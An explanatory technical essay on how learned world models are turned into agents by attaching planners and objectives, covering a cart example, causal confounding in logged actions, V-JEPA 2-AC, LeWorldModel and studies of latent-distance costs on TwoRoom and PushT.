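# Turning learned world models into agents by adding a planner

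## Prediction, planning and the difference between them

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, such as where a ball will roll, what the next frame of a video will show, or what a web page will display after a click. A planner is a procedure that uses such predictions to choose what to do. Together they make an agent, a system that selects actions to achieve a goal. Researchers have built such agents to play board games and video games, move robot arms, and operate websites, and their methods differ a good deal in how they connect the model to the planner.

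The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, surveyed more than 400 works and found several usages. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards, the term means learned dynamics that let an agent imagine futures before acting. In computer vision, it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes. A more consequential disagreement is over whether a model must be used for decisions to count as a world model. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), lists three properties that separate a world model from a generic predictor: it predicts the effects of specific actions, it can chain predictions over many steps, and its predictions are used for decisions. Chu and colleagues treat the last property as optional, so by their definition a weather emulator can be a world model even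 without a planner. The looser definition is better suited to asking how a predictor becomes an agent, because the stricter one already assumes that the predictions are used for decisions.

### The working vocabulary

A camera image contains many numbers, most of them irrelevant to any decision. Many world models therefore begin with an encoder, which compresses the image into a latent state, the list of numbers the model uses to summarise a situation and express its predictions. In an action-conditioned model, the predictor takes the current latent state z and a proposed action a, and returns the next latent state z′ or a probability distribution over it, p(z′ | z, a).

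A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. Its horizon is the number of steps it covers. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence that happened in the real environment. This distinction is useful because a small error at one step of a rollout feeds into the next, so a long rollout can end in a state that the real environment could never reach.

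A world model predicts outcomes, but preferring one outcome to another requires an objective, a rule that scores them either as a reward to increase or as a cost (such as distance to a goal) to reduce. The planner searches for actions whose predicted outcomes score well. A policy is a function that maps a situation directly to an action without this search, much as a reflex does. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines value relative to a policy, as the expected sum of rewards if that policy picks every action from then on. The same state can therefore have a high value under one policy and a low value under another, and changing the reward may change every value.

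Within this list, Chu and colleagues distinguish sharply between the world model and the planner. They call the world model "descriptive" because it approximates how states evolve under actions, and the planner "normative" because it uses those predictions to choose actions that optimise an objective. Policies, value functions and search procedures all belong to the planner, and the reward is also outside the model.

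### A cart on a line

A cart stands at position 0 on a line and accepts three actions: −1, 0 and +1. A model of the cart has learned that the next position equals the current position plus the action, so it returns 1 for +1 and −1 for −1. Its predictions are perfect, but nothing in the rule ranks one position above another. Training the model on more cart movements would not add such a ranking.

Now add an objective. The goal is position 2, and the cost of an action sequence is the cart's distance from the goal, added up over the predicted steps. The planner is a loop:

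1. List every sequence of two actions. With three actions there are 3 × 3 = 9.
2. Roll the model forward through each sequence from the current position.
3. Add up the distances from the goal at the two predicted positions.
4. Execute the first action of the cheapest sequence, read off the cart's real position, and start again.

| Actions | Predicted positions | Cost if the goal is 2 | Cost if the goal is −2 |
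|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 7 |
| +1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 6 |
| +1, −1 | 1, 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0, +1 | 0, 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 5 | 3 |
| −1, +1 | −1, 0 | 5 | 3 |
| −1, 0 | −1, −1 | 6 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | −1, −2 | 7 | 1 |

With the goal at 2, the loop picks (+1, +1) and moves the cart to 1. From there (+1, 0) ranks best, so the cart moves to 2, where (0, 0) keeps it at zero distance from the goal and it stays. If someone pushes the cart back to −3, it returns to 2. The system now pursues a goal in any ordinary sense, although the only additions are a distance formula and a four-step loop. Moving the goal to −2 reverses the ranking of the sequences but changes none of the predictions in the table.

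Keeping the model and the planner separate also makes faults easier to find. Suppose the objective counted only the final position. At position 1, the sequences (0, +1) and (+1, 0) would then tie, since both end at 2. A planner that broke the tie in favour of waiting would wait, replan from 1, and wait forever. The model's predictions are correct here, and the fault is in the objective and the tie-break. Chu and colleagues argue for the distinction partly because confusing the model with the planner hides whether a failure came from wrong dynamics or from a wrong objective or search. Confusing them also makes it harder to use one model with many planners.

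A model can also be wrong without affecting the planner's choice, so improving its predictions does not necessarily make a better agent. If the cart model placed every predicted position 0.3 too far to the right, the planner would still choose (+1, +1), because it only compares candidates. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) builds on this observation by isolating the part of a model's prediction error that determines the planner's choice. Across 18 combinations of model and task, reductions in that part had a rank correlation of 0.82 with better selection, making it a more reliable guide than total prediction error.

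The number of possible action sequences for the cart is 3 to the power of the horizon, so ten steps give 59,049 sequences and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Checking them all, which Murphy calls forward search, takes computation that grows exponentially with depth. A robot arm's joints can move by any amount, so it has no finite list of actions to search.

### Planning now or planning beforehand

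The cart's planner runs only when the cart has to choose an action, which Murphy calls decision-time planning. Background planning instead uses the model during training. The system generates imagined experience and uses it to improve a policy, which then supplies actions directly. For the cart, background planning would produce a small lookup table: move right below 2, stay at 2, move left above 2. The cart could then use the table to head for 2 without the loop or the model.

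Moving the goal means recalculating the table but changing only one number in the loop. Murphy names this flexibility as the advantage of decision-time planning, because developers can train a world model on data without rewards and then optimise any reward they like. The drawback is speed, as the search runs again at every step. A value function allows a compromise, in which the planner looks a step or two ahead and adds the estimated value of the state it reaches.

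Researchers developed decision-time planning for domains such as board games, where they knew the exact rules and the computation was feasible, and background planning for domains with unknown dynamics and a need for fast responses. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) describes this history and compares the two approaches. It found that classic decision-time methods did worse than classic background methods, but modern decision-time methods could match or beat modern background methods when the system also learned from real experience or had to transfer to a new task.

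Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, is a simple example of background planning. The system alternates between real and imagined steps and applies the same learning update to both, but only the real steps update the model. When it acts, "no planning intervenes between perception and action", as Sutton writes in his overview *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, he tested the system on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the exit. Without imagined steps, it learned one more move on each trip, counting back from the exit. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. The experiment isolates the benefit of the model well, but the maze was small enough for Sutton to keep everything in tables,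 so the result is weak evidence about harder problems.

### Attached and co-trained planners

Planners also differ in whether they influence the model's training. An attached planner is one that engineers add to a world model they trained without it, as in the cart example. A co-trained planner influences the model during training, either through the data its actions generate or through the training signal.

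In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) first trained a large neural network to model a game environment without a task, then attached a small controller and trained it to perform a task using the network. MuZero, a game-playing program, is a clear case of co-training, because its model learns to predict the results of its own tree search. Dreamer also trains its model and policy together, with the policy learning from imagined experience.

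Murphy warns that a planner added after the model is trained may query it about states missing from its training data, where its predictions are unreliable, and recommends interleaving the two kinds of learning. According to Oh, joint training produces compact representations that fit the behaviour, while training in stages is more stable and easier to interpret. Attached planners give more direct evidence of how readily an existing predictor becomes an agent, because MuZero's results show what a model can do for a planner it was trained with, and a forecasting model was not trained with one.

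World action models blur the line between prediction and planning by generating an action and a picture of its consequences together, but the two roles remain. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sampled several actions from the same state to measure how much a perfect choice among them would improve success. Picking at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and picking the action with the best real outcome succeeded 79.2% of the time. No planner can see real outcomes in advance, so 79.2% is a ceiling. To capture any of that gain from the predicted pictures, the system still needs an objective to score them.

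An agent may plan even without a separate world model. The usual definition of decision-time planning requires an explicit world model, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a looser one, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of actions and evaluates their consequences. Murphy also notes a theoretical result that a system that can learn to achieve any multi-step goal must have learned a world model, at least implicitly. This result does not establish how far a predictor is from being an agent.

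### A short history

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces model-based reinforcement learning to two parallel origins in 1990. One was Dyna, which came out of dynamic programming, a family of methods for computing the best behaviour from a complete model of a task. The other was work on recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Jürgen Schmidhuber was publishing on such models that year, and he returned to the idea in a 2018 paper with David Ha. They trained a controller entirely inside the model's "hallucinated dream" and then transferred it to the actual environment. Later that year, Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented PlaNet in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). PlaNet learned dynamics from small images and chose its actions by decision-time planning in latent space. In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed a general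 architecture for autonomous machines. Chu and colleagues list its modules as perception, a world model, an actor that chooses actions, a cost that serves as the objective, and a short-term memory. Visual world models for planning increasingly follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) that LeCun advocates, which predicts latent states without reconstructing pixels.

### Why the conversion matters

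Some researchers propose building powerful predictors as a safer alternative to agents. A prominent example is Scientist AI, a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that would explain and forecast without pursuing goals. The cart shows both the appeal of this approach and the worry about it. Its model had no preferences, yet a few lines of code made it part of a goal-seeking system without changing the model. But the cart was an easy case, because its model already took actions as input and predicted their results exactly, a distance formula fully specified the goal, and there were only nine possible action sequences. A large predictor trained on video or text may have none of these advantages, and how much protection comes from leaving out the planner depends on how hard they are to supply.

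## Making a predictor respond to actions

Unlike the cart's model, most large video predictors do not accept an action as input. They learn from footage with no record of actions, and they continue a clip from its opening frames. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) classes OpenAI's video generator Sora as passive when people use it as a forecaster, along with the base versions of Cosmos, Nvidia's family of video models.

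Suppose a passive model of the cart was trained on videos of a driver who always headed for position 2. Starting from 0, it correctly predicts 1 and then 2, because that is what usually follows. But a planner whose goal is −2 needs a prediction for the actions (−1, −1), and the model doesn't take actions as input. All nine rows of the cart's table get the same predicted positions and the same cost, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them. Generating many videos and picking one that ends at −2 would not help much, since a video doesn't include the actions that would produce it.

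In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express the difference in the notation of causal inference. A passive model makes an observational prediction, P(future | history), while a planner needs an interventional one, P(future | history, do(actions)). Here "do" means that someone sets the actions from outside, regardless of what the people in the recordings would have done.

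### Hidden causes in recorded behaviour

The obvious way to make a predictor respond to actions is to record the actions too, and to train on examples that pair a history and an action with the observation that followed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes action-conditioned training this way. The planner can then input its actions to the predictor, but the predictions can still be wrong.

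*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) shows why with a toy problem called FuzzyBear. An agent walks into a forest, meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5, and then hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. A model has to predict the reward from the actions alone, without knowing which bear the agent met.

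An agent that hugs whatever it meets will earn an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But the training records come from an agent that could see the bear. If that agent hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies, then 90% of the recorded hugs involve a teddy, and their average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. The model learns 0.85, which accurately summarizes the records but overestimates the reward for hugging whatever the agent meets.

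The error changes the decision when Rezende and colleagues add the option of staying at home for a reward of 0.6. A planner using the model goes to the forest, where even an agent that sees the bear before choosing can average at most 0.5.

Writing s for the bear, a₀ for entering the forest, a₁ for hugging and r for the reward, the two predictions are:

- observational: p(r | a₀, a₁) = Σₛ p(s | a₀, a₁) p(r | s, a₁)
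- interventional: p(r | do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σₛ p(s | a₀) p(r | s, a₁)

The observational and interventional predictions differ only in the weight given to each bear. In the records, a hug is evidence that the bear was a teddy, so the observational weight depends on a₁. A hug imposed by a planner is not evidence about the bear. More records from the same agent would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical version, in which a model could learn from hospital data that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

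They consider collecting data from an agent that ignores the bear, but an agent acting at random takes a very long time to reach interesting situations. They propose instead giving the model a variable from inside the agent's network that lies between what the agent saw and what it did. This works when the engineers also built the agent and can read its internals, which isn't possible for the people in internet video.

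Yu and colleagues describe when ordinary training on logged actions is good enough. The log has to contain whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and the data have to cover the actions the planner will consider. They think simulators and many tabletop robots meet these conditions, but much recent work does not. Papers often simply assume that the conditions hold. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), for instance, assumes the standard conditions and then treats its video model's conditional prediction as the interventional one.

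### V-JEPA 2-AC step by step

V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's model for controlling a robot arm, is a well-documented example of converting a passive video predictor into one that responds to actions. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on internet video, without action data, to predict the latent features of patches hidden from each clip. This produced an encoder with about a billion parameters and a small predictor for the hidden features.

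The second stage kept only the encoder. Its weights stayed frozen, and the team trained a new predictor from robot recordings, using under 62 hours of them. So the passive forecaster did not itself become the action-conditioned model. What carried over was a way of describing images, and the robot data had to supply the link between movements and their results. (For comparison the team also converted Cosmos, and there they did fine-tune the forecaster itself on the robot data.)

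The training data pass through five steps:

1. A program cuts the recordings into four-second clips at four frames a second, which gives 16 frames per clip.
2. The frozen encoder turns each frame, separately, into a 16 × 16 grid of features with 1,408 numbers in each cell. Call this grid zₖ for frame k.
3. The robot's log supplies the state of its hand, sₖ, as seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper.
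4. The action aₖ is the change in those seven numbers between frame k and frame k + 1. It is therefore the movement the arm made, which may differ from the command it received.
5. The predictor, a transformer with about 300 million parameters, reads actions, hand states and image features in time order and outputs ẑₖ₊₁, its estimate of the next frame's features. It can use the current and earlier frames but not later ones.

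Two losses train the predictor. The teacher-forcing loss compares each prediction with the features of the frame that really came next:

L_teacher = (1/15) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁‖₁, with k running from 1 to 15.

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. "Teacher forcing" means that the predictor always receives the real features of the earlier frames, even if its own last prediction was poor. A planner's rollouts offer no such help, so the rollout loss gives the predictor some practice without it:

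L_rollout = ‖P(a₁, a₂; s₁, z₁) − z₃‖₁.

Here P is the predictor applied twice. It predicts frame 2 from frame 1, then frame 3 from its own prediction of frame 2, and the loss measures the error at frame 3. The training objective is L_teacher + L_rollout. Because the rollout is only two steps long, the objective doesn't directly penalise errors that build up over ten steps.

This procedure uses no rewards, task labels or success labels. The recordings include failures as well as successes, which probably helps with coverage, because a model trained only on competent behaviour would have few examples of what bad movements do. It is harder to judge whether the recordings meet the requirement about hidden causes, because people operated the arm by remote control and may have reacted to something that the single camera view used for training did not show.

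Assran and colleagues found some direct evidence that the predictor learned what actions do. They trained a separate decoder to turn its predicted features into pictures, then ran the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. The predicted cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed in place when it was open. A passive model could not have produced both pictures from the same starting frame except by chance. However, the model predicted the direction of movement more accurately than its size. In a reaching test where the true movement was 0.1 along one axis, the action whose predicted result came closest to the goal image was only about 0.05.

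### Other ways to connect actions to predictions

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, took an encoder that had learned from still images. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and gives each patch a list of features, and it stays frozen throughout. A small network converts the action into a vector, and the model attaches a copy of that vector to every patch. The predictor then reads the last few frames and estimates all the patches of the next frame together. Its loss is the squared distance between prediction and reality:

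L_pred = ‖p(enc(oₜ₋ₕ…oₜ), φ(aₜ₋ₕ…aₜ)) − enc(oₜ₊₁)‖²

where o is an image, h the number of past frames, enc the frozen encoder, φ the network that processes the action and p the predictor. The model can also draw its predictions as pictures, but only so that people can inspect them. When Zhou and colleagues let the picture-drawing loss influence the predictor, planning got worse.

Freezing the encoder simplifies training because the target zₜ₊₁ stays fixed. If the encoder and predictor learn together, they can collapse, which means the encoder maps every image to the same list of numbers and the predictor scores perfectly by repeating it. The drawback of a frozen encoder is that the model can use only the information the original encoder kept.

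LeWorldModel trains both parts from scratch and prevents collapse with an extra loss term. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use an encoder of about 5 million parameters, which reduces each frame to a single vector, and a predictor of about 10 million. The complete loss is

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z),

where Z is the collection of latent vectors in a training batch and λ is a weight, set to 0.1. SIGReg pushes the vectors towards an even, bell-shaped cloud. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and measures along each one how far the values depart from a normal distribution. A collapsed encoder puts every vector at one point and scores badly on all of them. Actions enter by adjusting the scale and offset of the signals in each layer of the predictor. These adjustments start at zero, so actions have no influence at first and gain it gradually during training.

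All three models need recordings labeled with actions, and most video has no such labels. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes latent-action models as a response to this shortage. These models replace the missing action with an inferred variable α, giving p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, αₜ). One network infers α from two successive frames, and another predicts the later frame from the earlier one and α. If the cart moves from 0 to 1 between frames, the first network might produce a code that means "moved right".

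A latent action code can be used for control only after a system learns which motor signal corresponds to it, and this requires some recordings with real actions. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) trains a small controller to map actions to codes. When the controller received only the robot's action, it produced codes that meant no movement, because the codes describe motion relative to the camera and the same arm movement looks different from different viewpoints. When it also received features from past frames, planning performance was similar to that of V-JEPA 2-AC, though below that of models designed specifically for the tasks.

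The codes must have limited capacity. Since α comes from a pair that includes the next frame, a large enough code could contain that frame, and the predictor would learn to copy it. Yet the same study found that higher-capacity codes could give the best planning results even when their rollouts were worse, so the right limit is not obvious.

*CLAW* (2026) learns its codes and its world model together from video without action labels, and can search over sequences of codes to reach a goal image. *OneLA* (2026) trains one video model across several domains and connects its codes to each system's native commands. Passive video can evidently provide much of what a controllable model needs, but it cannot guarantee that the model learns what the agent's actions cause. For example, two frames of a moving branch do not show whether the agent or the wind moved it. Yu and colleagues argue that when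 a learned network infers the actions from human video, the data generally do not determine what would happen if an agent took a given action. A successful test is therefore evidence about the whole pipeline, including the network that inferred the actions.

### Where the interface breaks

V-JEPA 2-AC receives its actions in coordinates fixed to the robot's base, which is often outside the camera's view. The image then doesn't show which direction a five-centimetre move along the x-axis would take, so the model has to infer it. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

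The team also measured how the camera's angle affected the model's errors. With the camera at various angles around the table, from roughly 35 to 85 degrees, they had the arm make 200 random moves and compared each one with the move that best explained the change in the image according to the model. The rotation of the inferred axes grew almost in proportion to the camera's angle, and the average error was about 1.6 cm on moves of about 5 cm. Because the error is so regular, a robot could correct it by making some random moves on arrival, working out the rotation and undoing it. The team suggested this but did not use it in their experiments. Adding views from a second camera to the training data made performance worse, because the model had no input for the camera's position.

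Murphy's warning about states missing from the training data also applies to actions, since a planner may try any action the interface accepts. Large movements were rare in the robot recordings, so Assran and colleagues limited every candidate action to at most about 13 cm. This keeps the planner near the data, but the limit is not part of the model, which does not flag unfamiliar actions.

A less expected failure occurs when actions change very little of the image. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (October 2026) studied it in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, using a simulated task called SLIM in which a small disc pushes small objects into coloured zones. LeWorldModel succeeded on 98% of trials of PushT, a standard task with one large block, but on only 3 of 1,200 trials of SLIM. A hand-written controller with access to the simulator's state solved three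 of SLIM's four difficulty levels every time, so at least those levels were solvable.

The encoder was at fault. Under the same random actions, 0.64% of the image changed per prediction step on PushT and 0.37% on SLIM. When so little changes, an encoder can ignore the disc and the objects with almost no increase in prediction loss. SIGReg does not prevent this, because it requires the latent vectors to vary but doesn't specify what they should vary with. When Strohm and colleagues estimated the disc's position from the latent state, they were off by 163 pixels on average, about the same as always guessing the mean position. The predictor had an action input, but changing the action hardly altered its output, so the planner scored every plan about the same.

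Their repair adds a small network h that has to recover the action from successive latent states:

L_inverse = ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖² + ‖h(zₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖².

An encoder that discards the disc cannot do well on this loss. With the loss added, the position error fell to 8.5 pixels and success rose from 0.3% to 35%. Shuffling the actions, so that h trained on wrong answers, left success at 0.2%, which rules out the extra network or computation as the cause of the improvement. Applying the loss only to the predictor had almost no effect, while applying it only to the encoder gave 30% success. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, success was 5% without the loss and 16% with it.

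The 35% average overstates the repaired model's ability, because most of it comes from 99% success on the easiest level, where the disc only has to travel to a zone. On the medium level the model reached 24%, but a policy that ignored the goal and always moved in one well-chosen direction reached 20%. The hard level is better evidence, since the model reached 16% and that policy reached zero. Nothing worked on the hardest level. The models were also small and tested in a two-dimensional simulation. With larger encoders, the repair restored the latent state but has not yet restored planning.

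The explanation is well supported, because the researchers directly varied how much of the image changed. Doubling the size of the objects left the share of the image that changed at 0.36%, and the unrepaired model still failed on all 400 trials. Lighter objects and a larger, faster disc raised that share to 1.10% and then 1.65%, and the unrepaired design succeeded on 10% and then 53% of trials.

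Engineers can check for this failure before attaching a planner by feeding the model different actions from the same state and measuring how much its predictions spread out relative to how far they move. Across 28 trained configurations, every model with a ratio below about 0.05 failed to plan. Above that value, success ranged from 1% to 83%, so passing the check is only weak evidence that the agent will be good.

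## Giving the planner an objective

The cart's objective needed only one line of arithmetic because the cart's state was a position. V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel were trained without rewards, so they don't score the futures they predict. Their latent states also have no entry marked "position" or "task complete". LeWorldModel's, for example, is a list of 192 numbers whose meanings nobody chose. Engineers who add a planner to such a model have to supply the score themselves.

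### Where the score comes from

The usual choice is a picture of the desired outcome. The encoder turns this picture into a latent state z_g, the model rolls a candidate action sequence forward to a predicted final state ẑ_H, and the cost is the squared distance between them:

C(a₁ … a_H) = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

Anyone with a picture of the finished task can supply this objective without further training data, but the picture has to exist before the robot has done the task. This is easy to arrange in research. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, use a later frame of a recording as the goal, which also guarantees that some action sequence reaches it. They expect that in real use the picture will come from a human demonstration or a method that generates sub-goals.

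A learned reward predictor is a network that estimates the reward r̂(z, a) for taking action a in latent state z. The planner adds these estimates along each rollout and searches for the action sequence with the highest total, as in PlaNet. The training data must include a reward for each step, so someone has to write a program that calculates it or label the recordings by hand. Either method can produce wrong rewards. Wang and colleagues trained one experimental model with a reward formula that was supposed to track a block's position but read the wrong entries of the simulator's state. They drew no conclusion about rewards from that model.

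A learned value function estimates what happens after the rollout ends. When the task is to reach a goal, it can estimate the number of steps left from ẑ_H to z_g. Engineers can train it on recordings without rewards, because any later frame can serve as the goal for an earlier one, and the recording shows how many steps separate them. However, the recordings must include the routes that the planner will need.

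Language is the easiest way for a user to state a goal, but a planner can't directly compute the distance between a sentence and a latent state. It needs a scoring model, such as a network trained on captioned images, to measure how well a predicted outcome matches the words. If the world model predicts only latent states, engineers also need either a way to turn those states into images or captioned recordings that link them to text. Whoever trains the scoring model largely determines what counts as achieving the user's goal.

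### When the exit lies away from the goal

Suppose a robot stands one metre from the east wall of a room, and its goal is one metre beyond that wall. The only exit is in the west wall, and the route through it is 20 metres long. The robot moves one metre per step and plans three steps ahead.

If the cost is the straight-line distance to the goal, walking to the east wall gives a cost of 1, while walking three steps towards the exit gives a cost of 5. The robot therefore goes to the wall, plans again and stays there. A 20-step horizon would solve the problem, because the plan through the exit would end at the goal with a cost of 0, but the search would be far larger. A value function based on the number of steps remaining solves it with the short horizon. The robot needs 21 more steps from the wall but only 17 from three steps along the route, so heading for the exit scores better.

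This example assumes that the planner's objective at least measures distance in metres, but latent distance may not. Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that perfect prediction doesn't determine which of two goals is closer in latent space. For example, a model that stores a robot's east–west position in centimetres and its north–south position in metres can predict every movement perfectly, yet a goal one metre east is 100 units away and a goal two metres north is only 2 units away. Swapping the units reverses the order without making any prediction worse. Latent distance may still work well, but low prediction error doesn't guarantee it.

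### Changing only the objective on TwoRoom

TwoRoom is a simulated task in which a dot moves between two rooms through a single door. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested the published LeWorldModel weights on it. The planner reached 84% of goals that lay 25 frames ahead in a recording, but only 14% of those 100 frames ahead, even with three times as many steps to get there.

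Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tested whether prediction error was the cause by comparing rollouts from a retrained copy of the model with real recordings. The planner planned at most 25 steps ahead. Even at 75 steps, the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

The latent distance was a much worse measure of progress toward the goal. Across 7,140 pairs of positions, its average rose from 15.9 for pairs under 20 units apart to 20.0 for pairs 60 to 80 units apart. After that it barely changed, and beyond about 120 units it fell slightly. A planner far from its goal therefore gets nearly the same score wherever it goes, and can sometimes improve its score by moving away. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts at distant goals, the dot finished farther from the goal than it started. Yet the latent state contained the dot's position, which a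 linear formula could recover with an average error of 1.7 units.

Singh then tried two other objectives without changing the world model. One decoded the predicted and goal positions and measured the distance between them. The other was a small network trained on recordings to estimate how many frames separate two states. Each success rate below comes from 50 attempts.

| Objective | Retrained copy, goal 25 frames ahead | Retrained copy, goal 100 frames ahead | Published weights, goal 100 frames ahead |
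|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 94% | 26% | 14% |
| Decoded position | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of frames | 98% | 98% | 34% |

The learned cost predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, but it produced better plans on the retrained copy. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, the learned cost was 24% higher when the wall was between them, while latent distance was 4% lower. Decoded distance ignores the wall by construction.

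The learned cost did much worse with the published weights because it had to score predicted states, and that model's predictions were further from the real states. When a version of the cost trained only on real frames scored predictions, its errors were 74% larger with the published weights and 3% larger with the retrained copy. The 34% in the table comes from a version that was also trained on predicted states, which only partly corrected the problem.

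Singh's results cover one environment and one training run per model, but *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar repair across three runs. They trained a network on 100,000 pairs of frames to predict the time between them. With this network, success on 100 distant goals rose from 7.0% to 96.7%. Shuffling the time labels reduced success to zero, so the improvement came from the timing information, not just from adding a network. In a related test, a much larger search using latent distance still succeeded only 2.5% of the time.

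They also found that latent distance was so uninformative because less than 1% of it reflected the dot's position, and the rest obscured that signal. When the planner used only the part that reflected position, success in the related test rose from 1.7% to 90.8%.

The learned cost works only if the recordings cover the doorway. When they rarely showed it, the cost failed every time, and adding doorway examples raised success to 100%. Rotating the dividing wall made the cost fail again, so it had learned only the original layout.

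The flattening of latent distance probably explains more of the original failures than the wall does. The evidence that the wall caused them, as in the example of the distant exit, is weak. With latent distance, Li and colleagues recorded 10% success for goals in the same room and 4% for goals across the wall, so the planner usually failed even when nothing was in its way. Singh's earlier study compared 110 pairs of goals matched for distance and found a 39-point advantage for goals in the same room. That advantage fell to 13 points after a correction to the scale of the actions, and became a 6-point disadvantage on another version of the model.

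### Scores at the wrong time, and waypoints

A planner that scores only the last state of its rollout can also fail because it replans before reaching that state. It may plan 25 steps, execute five and then plan again, so it discards the part of the plan that it scored. The cart that waited forever at position 1 had this problem. Vesessook and Yang studied it in models like LeWorldModel in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Scoring the state at the moment of replanning restored performance on TwoRoom and PushT, the block-pushing task. Adding up the cost over every step helped on a broader set of tasks.

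These changes were not enough for navigation tasks that mislead the planner. On a version of TwoRoom called Far Door, the best objective that gave each plan a single score reached 26.5% success, even though some of those tested included a learned value estimate. Choosing waypoints and using a local controller to move between them reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Waypoints divide a long detour into short trips, where latent distance works best. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also did well, so the recorded routes may explain some of the improvement.

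The 26.5% is far below the success rates above 95% that Singh and Li and colleagues obtained from learned costs. The tasks and training methods differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that adding a value estimate doesn't reliably fix the problem by itself.

### Does the score put plans in the right order?

Because a planner only compares candidates, its objective just has to rank them correctly, a property that Wang and colleagues call decision-metric alignment. For any two action sequences a and b, it requires

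C_latent(a) < C_latent(b) exactly when C_real(a) < C_real(b),

where C_real measures how far from the goal the sequence ends in the simulator.

To test it, they took 30 pairs of starts and goals from PushT, ran 64 action sequences for each pair in both the model and the simulator, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. LeWorldModel had a correlation of 0.28 and succeeded at 49.3% of tasks. They then trained it with two extra losses. One was for recovering the action between successive states, as in the repair by Strohm and colleagues, and the other was for predicting the demonstrated action from the current state and the goal. The correlation rose to 0.41 and success to 92.7%. Simple decoders recovered the state and actions about equally well from both models, so the extra losses changed how the latent space arranged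 this information more than how much of it the space contained.

Ranking doesn't explain the whole improvement. With only the action-recovery loss, the correlation was just as high, at 0.42, but the success rate was 64.0%. The gap between the original and improved models also shrank with longer training. After ten passes through the data, the improved model reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel.

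In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran the planner's final candidates for two published models in the simulator, including those the planner had rejected. With a small search on PointMaze, a navigation task, at least one candidate succeeded in 90.3% of episodes, but the best-scoring candidate succeeded in only 56.2%. With a much larger search, the best-scoring candidate succeeded 75.7% of the time and a randomly chosen finalist 76.9%. The larger search had already used the score to discard most of the bad plans, and the score could not distinguish among those that remained.

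They also separated errors in the distance measure from errors in prediction by scoring each candidate's real outcome instead of its predicted one. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means choosing at random, the error on PointMaze fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of it came from the predictor. On PushT it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even perfect predictions would have left most of the error. Singh's conclusion that the objective is the bottleneck therefore doesn't hold for every task.

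### Building a value function into the latent space

Another option is to train the encoder so that distance in latent space already works as a value function. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, define

V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖,

where E is the encoder, s a state and g a goal. Each step spent away from the goal costs 1, so V should be lower for states that need more steps. For a recorded move from s to s′, training compares V(s, g) with the cost of that step plus the value of the next state:

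δ = −1 + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g)

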